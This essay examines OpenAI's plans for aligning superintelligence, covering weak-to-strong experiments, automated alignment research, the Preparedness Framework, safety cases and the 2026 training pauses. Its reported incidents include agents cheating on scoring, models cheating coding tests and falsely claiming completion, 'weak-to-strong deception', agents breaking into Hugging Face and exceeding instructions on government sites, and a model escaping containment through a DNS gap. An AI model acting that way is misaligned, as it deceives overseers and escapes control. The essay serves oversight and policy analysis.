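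The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. According to a footnote, success meant convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. If the team fell short, it hoped its findings would help everyone "plan appropriately". OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether it would hold back its capabilities work in that case.

OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fixed the amount, however much computing power OpenAI bought later. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023, it was promising 20. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be 2% of it.

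Leike explained the reasoning behind the plan in a 2023 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps no living human could. But he argued that people only have to align the next model, which he called GPT-N+1. If human researchers can do that, an aligned AI system as capable as they are should be able to do it too. Its aligned successor could then align the model after that, and so on up to superintelligence. At every step, people have to be confident that the new model is aligned enough to use for alignment research.

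### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first research paper in December 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the superintelligence.

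The strong model, or student, trains on answers supplied by the weak model, its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Researchers compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. They report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher's answers, errors included, would have a PGR of 0. A student can do better because it already learned a great deal in its original training. The teacher's answers may be enough to show it which task to do, even when some are wrong.

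Students outperformed their teachers in this early work, but *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that a persistent gap remains between such students and models trained on correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists several methods Burns and colleagues tried to improve on plain training. One was a confidence loss, which encourages the student to keep its own answer when it confidently disagrees with its teacher. Another was bootstrapping, a small-scale version of Leike's plan for GPT-N+1 in which each model in a chain teaches the next, stronger one.

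The analogy has weaknesses. Language models learn from so much human writing that human errors may be easier for a future model to predict and copy than a small model's errors. Researchers could also calculate the PGR only because they had the correct answers, which supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't have. And a student that merely learns from a poor teacher has no reason to mislead it, but *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) cites evidence of "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves well where its teacher can check and worse where it can't.

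*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) adds a theoretical objection. In its mathematical framework, a model trained on weak answers doesn't converge on the right solution even with unlimited data, and cleaning up the answers first isn't enough either. The paper proposes a method with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical.

The experiment later became a test of automated research. In April 2026, Anthropic had two of its researchers spend seven days on four of the most promising methods from earlier work, using two small open models as teacher and student. They reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum, then worked on the problem for another five days and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour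 days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' time. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, so a laboratory can easily afford the extra time.

This is an impressive result on a narrow problem. In its technical report, Anthropic says the agents also cheated on the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. The agents were very good at raising a score, which is useful for alignment only as far as the score measures what researchers care about.

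### The end of the Superalignment team

The team that started this work was gone by then. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI became public in mid-May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Altman. On 17 May, Leike explained on X why he was leaving too. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

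*What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* (Palazzolo) reports that Leike complained about influence as well as resources. He wanted Superalignment to have more say over the company's work and said the disagreements had reached a "breaking point". He ended by urging the colleagues he was leaving to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Goldman, 2024). Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team of about 25 people and would move its work into other research groups.

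Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. The team could also ask for extra computing power between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely rejected its requests. The sources named two executives involved, Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, and did not say whether Altman made any of these decisions himself.

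Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One source also told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024. The announcement was also unclear about who would get the computing power, since it pledged the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said many teams would contribute. But neither ambiguity explains why OpenAI kept refusing requests from the team it had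 called its main research bet on the problem, and then closed the team with more than three years to go.

The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring was adding about that much to its computing costs. This money goes to monitoring current models and doesn't fulfil the 2023 pledge to research future ones.

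Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep increasing its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". That resembles the threshold reading of Altman's later condition, since it ties the amount of safety needed to the model. In the passages that Kahn quotes, they did not address the missing computing power. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing much more than theoretical work for later ones. Testing fits the policy of gradual release, but OpenAI had founded the team because it expected the methods that worked on current models to fail on superintelligence.

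### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

Altman announced a broader goal on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. He said in a livestream that the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The later system would handle entire research projects on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives its deadline as March 2028.

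The Superalignment team's four years would have ended in July 2027, when OpenAI had hoped to have solved the problem with the help of an automated researcher. The automated researcher is now due eight months after that date.

The purpose of building an automated researcher has changed too. In 2023 it was alignment, which is now one of several uses. Leike told 80,000 Hours that building a system that was good at machine learning research was not his team's job. He thought such systems were coming whether OpenAI built them or not, and that his team had to make them trustworthy enough to use for alignment. By 2025, building one had become a goal for the whole company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

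Altman and Pachocki described the goal more cautiously in June 2026. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They said alignment is a hard research problem in its own right, and that people will need AI to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives alongside them. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want*" called this a retreat from fully autonomous research, but said it was unclear whether the reasons were technical or social.

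OpenAI's plan now called for less autonomy, but its date and ambition had changed little. In June, an automated AI researcher was still the first of the company's three goals. In September, OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward building one by March 2028 and described a system that would work under human supervision.

The September post also announced that OpenAI had met its target for the intern, by its own measurements. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post gives several figures for the growth of agents inside the company:

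| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agent work per workday of human labour, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour workdays |
| Daily agent use by the median researcher | More than $600 at public prices |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 at public prices |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours that needed human intervention | Over half |
| High-level planning as a share of agents' output | Minimal |

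The 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher. As recently as May, agents at OpenAI had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the new figure as more than three days of research output for every human day. But OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not how much they achieved, so the total would include time spent on failed approaches.

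OpenAI says the pace of research probably isn't rising as fast as these numbers, because the tasks that agents can't do become the new bottlenecks. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

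The post doesn't give the most important number for Altman's condition, which is the share of agents' work that went to alignment rather than capabilities. It sorts the work into phases such as designing, building and analysing, so the published figures could look the same whether agents spent 2% or 40% of their time on alignment.

### Whether people can trust the helper

An obvious objection to the plan is that it seems circular, because OpenAI would need to solve alignment to get an AI researcher it could trust to solve alignment.

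Leike told 80,000 Hours that a system helping with alignment research would have a big opportunity to steer people toward techniques that don't work, and that it or its successors could gain power that way. If it wrote a paper, a human reader might not find all the flaws. He pointed out that human scientists have got away with fake research for decades.

His answer was that the helper doesn't have to be perfectly aligned, only aligned enough for people to trust its research. Checking work is usually easier than doing it. People can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and employers can tell whether someone is doing a job well even if they couldn't do it themselves. He thought the same was true of research, though people sometimes misjudge it. He was also encouraged that RLHF had worked much better on early models than he had expected. He accepted that this didn't show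 it would work on superintelligence, but thought that since failure on simple systems would have been a reason for pessimism, success was some reason for optimism.

This deals with the circularity at the first step. A model with roughly human ability needs much less alignment than a superintelligence, because people can check its work. But the argument holds only if people can check the work that matters.

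*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that using AI to do alignment research could end with people confidently releasing a misaligned system. The researchers think this could happen even if the research does find solutions and the first AI helper isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

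They divide research into crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. On the hardest fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model implies about a strong, dangerous one. Nobody can safely check the answer by giving the strong model a chance to do serious harm. In physics, later experiments corrected the false belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. But an error about the alignment of a powerful system might become visible only after its release, when correcting it could be impossible.

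Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose, for illustration, that ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would miss it together, the overall chance is at least 5%, about half a million times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect research done by AI to be especially prone to this problem, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes.

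They also expect AI mistakes to be harder to notice than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a scheming test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

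Leike's smartphone comparison is weakest for the final judgement that a model is safe. A buyer soon finds out if a phone doesn't work, and can return it. The same is true of crisp tasks, but this judgement is fuzzy, and the plan calls for one at every generation. People make it badly too, but they make fewer correlated mistakes than AI does, and their mistakes are more familiar.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the good behavior carries over to tasks that are hard to check, or they could use AI to help people check the hard ones. Leike and Sutskever proposed the same two lines of research in 2023. Bowkis and colleagues judged that by May 2026 there had been minimal progress on training agents to do hard fuzzy tasks reliably.

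### Whether automation helps capabilities more

Even a trustworthy AI doing research could leave alignment further behind capabilities if it were better at capabilities work. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect that it would be. Capabilities researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers have no such direct measure of success, so more of their work is hard to evaluate. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that current training methods already improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and doubts that alignment will necessarily outpace general intelligence.

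*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 on known problems such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. However, the humans got only one attempt, and the methods were compared on existing benchmarks. The agents didn't seem to need guidance from experienced researchers on these problems.

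Two months later, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how the benchmarks are created. People were still crucial to that work, especially for coming up with ideas, and the agents were not good enough at finding cheating. So agents can already do useful alignment research once somebody has defined success. After its weak-to-strong study, Anthropic similarly concluded that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

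In the earlier worked example, the company gained 8 units of safety for every 10 of capability, a ratio of 0.8. If agents made capabilities research three times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, the company would gain 16 units of safety and 30 of capability in the same period, and the ratio would fall to about 0.53. The ratio would improve only if agents sped up alignment research more than capabilities research. If they sped up both by a factor of three, the ratio would stay at 0.8, but the company would reach the same dangerous shortfall in a third of the time.

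Leike replied in 2023 that AI systems would end up doing research anyway, so it made sense to direct them toward alignment at least as much as toward capabilities. The systems doing alignment work could then advance along with the systems that need aligning. He also said that his plan was not the world's only option, and mentioned trying to gain more time as another.

This is a good answer if the company actually divides the work that way. A lab can make up for slower progress in alignment by giving it more agents and computing power, but it has to keep making that choice while other teams want the same chips for products. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team is the best evidence of its past choices, and it isn't encouraging. Anthropic also wants to automate alignment research so that safety can keep pace, and it faces the same choice.

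OpenAI now says it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities. It also says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It wants governments to require AI companies to report publicly on their progress toward recursive self-improvement. An obvious figure to include would be the share of agents' time and computing power that goes to alignment.

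## When OpenAI says it would slow down or stop

Altman's demand that alignment stay ahead of capabilities constrains OpenAI only if the company has to act when alignment falls behind. Such a commitment needs a trigger, a required action, a decision-maker, and preferably an outside check. Most of OpenAI's commitments lack at least one of these. In 2026, however, the company twice stopped some of its most important training, so its conduct can now be compared with its promises.

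### The promises of 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that developers like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. He thought outsiders might at some point need to review a system before its training begins. He also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

The call for audits has a clear trigger because everyone can see when a company releases a product. The other measures have no such trigger, nor do the post's proposals to limit the growth of computing power and to slow down at "critical junctures".

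In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote for OpenAI that superintelligence would probably need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and exempt smaller ones. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers release and protect their models. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it would likely set, and individual countries could follow.

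The three also suggested that leading developers might agree, with the new authority's backing, to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, but they named no rate. Such a limit would control only the speed of development. In the earlier worked example, the safety a model needs grows with the square of its capability. If an agreement held capability growth to 20% a year, the required safety would still rise by 44% a year, and alignment would have to keep up.

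This is the only one of OpenAI's 2023 proposals in which someone other than a developer could make a developer slow down. It is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same post, where the three wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use could do much to make their inspectorate practical. But an authority able to find every large training run for auditing could also find those runs to enforce a ban, and if secret projects would defeat the ban, they would defeat the audits too.

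### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy linking measured levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. It is the nearest thing the company has to the threshold reading of Altman's condition, on which safety must reach the level that a model's capability requires. OpenAI published a trial version in December 2023, which worked in four steps:

1. OpenAI would test a model at least every time its effective training compute doubled. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a method that halved the cost of training would double it without any new chips.
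2. Before the tests, OpenAI would train a copy of the model to be good at dangerous tasks, to find out what a determined attacker might get from it. It would score the model with and without its safeguards.
3. Each score would be low, medium, high or critical. There was one for each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously.
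4. If any risk was still above medium with the safeguards in place, OpenAI would not release the model. If any was still critical, it would not develop the model further.

A group of OpenAI staff would advise, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the leadership.

*OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first praised the plan for setting conditions in advance and in public. It then reconsidered the thresholds, withdrew most of the praise, and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower them in the final version. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked the separate thresholds for release and for further training. He warned that no tester can find everything that users will eventually find in a released model, so the thresholds need a safety margin.

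OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI kept only two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even to continue developing it.

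At the Critical level in each of the three areas, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the document. The company can therefore end a halt by writing the missing standard and deciding that it meets it. OpenAI would be setting the conditions for resuming work while under pressure to resume it, though somebody has to write the first standard for a new danger, and OpenAI knows its own models best.

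OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Other companies have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind refers them to internal councils.

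A model's capabilities trigger these rules, and alignment counts only as one of the safeguards. Several of the abilities most relevant to loss of control, including hiding abilities during tests, resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards, are ones OpenAI classes as research subjects, with no threshold at which it must stop. If a model is High or Critical in one of the three main areas, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would withstand any such behaviour it has discovered. The rules would not require a halt if a model deceived its overseers but fell below High in all three areas.

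The self-improvement threshold may matter most in the next few years. A model is Critical in this area if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would treat either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace as evidence of this. At that pace, an advance like the one from its reasoning model o1 to the successor o3 would take about four weeks. Meeting OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would therefore bring the company close to the point where its own policy requires a halt, and perhaps past it.

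The framework also has a clause on what it calls marginal risk, which allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

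The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get a powerful hacking model from another company, OpenAI prevents less harm by restricting its own. The reasoning fails for misalignment, because a rival's uncontrolled model does not make OpenAI's model any safer to run, and the world would then have two dangerous systems instead of one. The clause is also hard to reconcile with Altman's statement of 13 September 2026 that no competitive pressure justifies letting capabilities get ahead of alignment.

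In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the 2025 Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August it promised a revision, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described as a rewrite. No third version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December.

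### What OpenAI had promised before the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) says that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them", and that this needs more technical work. It also says safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wanted the leading labs to agree on shared safety principles, which it compared to building codes and fire standards.

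The principle only covers the decision to "deploy," so a developer could train a superintelligence it couldn't control and still comply, as long as it didn't release it. But AI systems can cause harm before they are deployed, as when agents running in a test broke into Hugging Face the following July.

The table sorts the main commitments OpenAI had made by the summer of 2026, including the promise in Altman's April 2026 list of principles.

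| Commitment | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post of February 2023 | A new release; "critical junctures" | Audit before release; slow down | Developers | Auditors, not named |
| Proposal of May 2023 | Capability or computing power above an unstated threshold | Inspection and restrictions | An international agency | The agency |
| Framework of April 2025 | A High or Critical capability | Withhold release; halt development | OpenAI's leadership | Outside testers, at OpenAI's discretion |
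| Statement of November 2025 | Superintelligence that nobody can align and control | Do not deploy | Not stated | None stated |
| Principles of April 2026 | Serious unsolved alignment problems | Solve them with others before proceeding | Not stated | Governments and international agencies might take part |

Only the framework includes both a trigger that OpenAI can test for and an action that OpenAI can take alone. The nonprofit's safety committee can also stop a release, although the nonprofit owns a large part of the company. The proposal with the strongest outside check depends on an agency that doesn't exist.

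### The summer pause

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. It stopped some work in July, which it announced in August, and stopped again in September for a different reason. Press reports have dated the pause to all three months.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several pauses of different lengths. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

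OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It didn't announce a halt to base model training, and it continued some smaller-scale work. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) was therefore right to call this a slowdown.

The company used the time to better isolate its test environments from one another and from the internet, and to remove shared services that agents might attack. It also extended alignment training to more stages of its largest runs and expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools.

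The new monitoring includes a small stopping rule. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

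This rule is more exact than the commitments above. It has a trigger and a deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It applies to one run at a time, so the company can't use it to judge whether its whole programme is moving too fast. But in July, when no such rule covered these tests, OpenAI's agents were active for days before the company understood what they were doing.

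On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had put its new safety and security requirements in place by then, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI doesn't mention approval by anyone outside the company.

### Releasing a Critical model

During these weeks OpenAI also faced the first real test of Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model then in development that had not taken part in the Hugging Face incident. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new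 kind of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused Astra work that didn't yet meet them, while other Astra work went on. Whether this complied with the rule to "halt further development" depends on how strictly the rule is read. On a strict reading, all Astra development had to stop until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. On a lenient reading, the controls announced on 7 August were that standard, so only work that fell short of them had to stop. OpenAI could also say that it had not yet rated the model Critical and was acting early.

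On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In one assessment, Astra had built a complete attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It based this partly on a test modelled on the July incident, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

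OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

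The release came 27 days after the first warning. In that time, the framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, strengthen its defences and restrict who could use the most dangerous abilities. But a reader of the 2025 document could reasonably have expected a Critical rating to cause a longer interruption. OpenAI set the standard, ran many of the tests and decided that the model had passed.

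It is also unclear who at OpenAI was doing this work. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached a dangerous threshold. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. The timing was strange, since the report appeared in August, between the first warning about Astra and the confirmed rating. Other staff may have taken over the assessments, and the Safety Advisory Group is a separate body.

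### "Paced by" alignment

The day before the Astra release, Altman told Axios at a G20 summit on innovation that OpenAI would be "paced by" progress on alignment and safety. Axios took him to mean that companies like his would have to slow their releases until their controls caught up with their models. He also said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that things had gone quite well so far.

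Safety work did hold up OpenAI's largest training run that summer, which offers some support for the remark. But Altman only made a prediction and didn't instruct anyone to do anything. Even if OpenAI released a stronger model every month, he could say that alignment was progressing quickly enough to permit it. To test the prediction, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI would have done without the safety work, and only the company can tell them.

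The company's own language was firmer. In the post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks", meaning the risks of developing and testing more capable models. Altman wrote 26 days later that alignment must stay ahead of capabilities. OpenAI's version compares safety with risk, as the threshold reading does.

### The September pause

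On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch also failed.

OpenAI announced a new pause about five days later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision came hours after the company disclosed a separate problem: its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. TechSpot found that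 OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape, and Altman and Brockman gave the same reason in November, although the timing had made the problem with government websites look like the cause.

This time OpenAI stopped both training and testing of its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to need further pauses as AI develops. Condon counted this as OpenAI's second halt in three months.

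On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline training environments and includes a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI had used its strongest models to search for ways out of these environments. A month later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools.

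The two pauses are the best evidence that Altman's condition affects OpenAI's behaviour. The company says that the summer's security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. There is no good reason to doubt this, because few companies in a race would twice stop their most important work for show.

But OpenAI paused both times because models had escaped containment, and it had not announced beforehand that it would stop at a given level of risk. The exception was the partial stop on Astra in August, which was triggered by a measured capability under a published policy. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had warned against just being reactive, but reacting was good enough in 2026 because the escapes were recoverable.

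The condition for resuming was also OpenAI's own confidence. On 28 August it was confident enough to restart its largest run, and the September escape came within a month. An outsider can therefore infer little from the company's confidence, though the August decision was not necessarily careless, since a different weakness may have caused the escape.

### A credible safety case

Between the two pauses, Altman set a stricter standard. He told Fortune in mid-September that OpenAI should have to make a credible safety case before it trains or releases a model, showing that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with human intent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and says the argument should stand up to challenge. Engineers have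 long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people.

Requiring a safety case would reverse the burden of proof. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can keep developing a model until there is evidence that it may be dangerous. If OpenAI needed a safety case, it would have to stop until it had evidence that the model was safe. The difference is greatest for a new kind of danger that nobody has a test for. A model with no bad results would pass the framework, but in a safety case OpenAI would have to explain why the absence of bad results is reassuring.

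Altman also applied the standard to training, which the November 2025 statement about deploying superintelligence did not cover. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for technical safeguards, how staff operate a run, and investigating misalignment incidents. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

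OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet do what Altman had described. It wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it treated this as an "aspirational north star". It doubted that developers could make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

This is candid, and it creates a problem for Altman's rule. If OpenAI must not train without a credible safety case, and can't yet write one to the usual standard, then either OpenAI should stop training or "credible" means something weaker than it does for a reactor. OpenAI evidently means something weaker. In the nuclear industry, a regulator can read an operator's safety case and refuse permission. Until somebody has that power over AI training, OpenAI's leadership decides whether its own safety case is credible.

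### Common standards for the labs

A company that stops alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, so OpenAI has increasingly asked for rules that bind everyone. After the November 2025 call for shared principles, Altman told Fortune that AI labs need common standards for developing, testing, monitoring and aligning their models. The same month, according to Constantin, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing development through joint action by the labs, together with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring. It promised concrete proposals soon.

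The US government seems unlikely to impose such rules soon. Condon reports that President Donald Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety with China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that by October some people in the industry were discussing a limit on how intelligent models may become. The idea came up at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, nonprofit leaders and government officials. Newton attributed the new urgency there partly to the Hugging Face incident.

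On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a version of this idea OpenAI's policy. They proposed two principles for the leading labs. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second would require a lab to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

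Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for limiting even well-aligned systems: "Something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." The yearly growth limit of May 2023 would have slowed AI but let it keep advancing indefinitely, while the new limits could in principle hold capability at one level for as long as people needed.

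OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which Constantin reports it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For a passage of two pieces with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options, so better models have lower perplexity.

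Perplexity would be useful in a negotiation because it is a single number that every lab can calculate, provided that they all test on the same unseen text. But the proposed limits are relative to people, who are bad at guessing the next word. Language models surpassed them at this years ago, so perplexity can't directly show how far a model exceeds human abilities at planning or research. It also mainly reflects the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in the summer, can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable agent.

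Altman and Brockman seem to recognise that the number isn't enough, because they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a better criterion for keeping control, but it is harder to measure.

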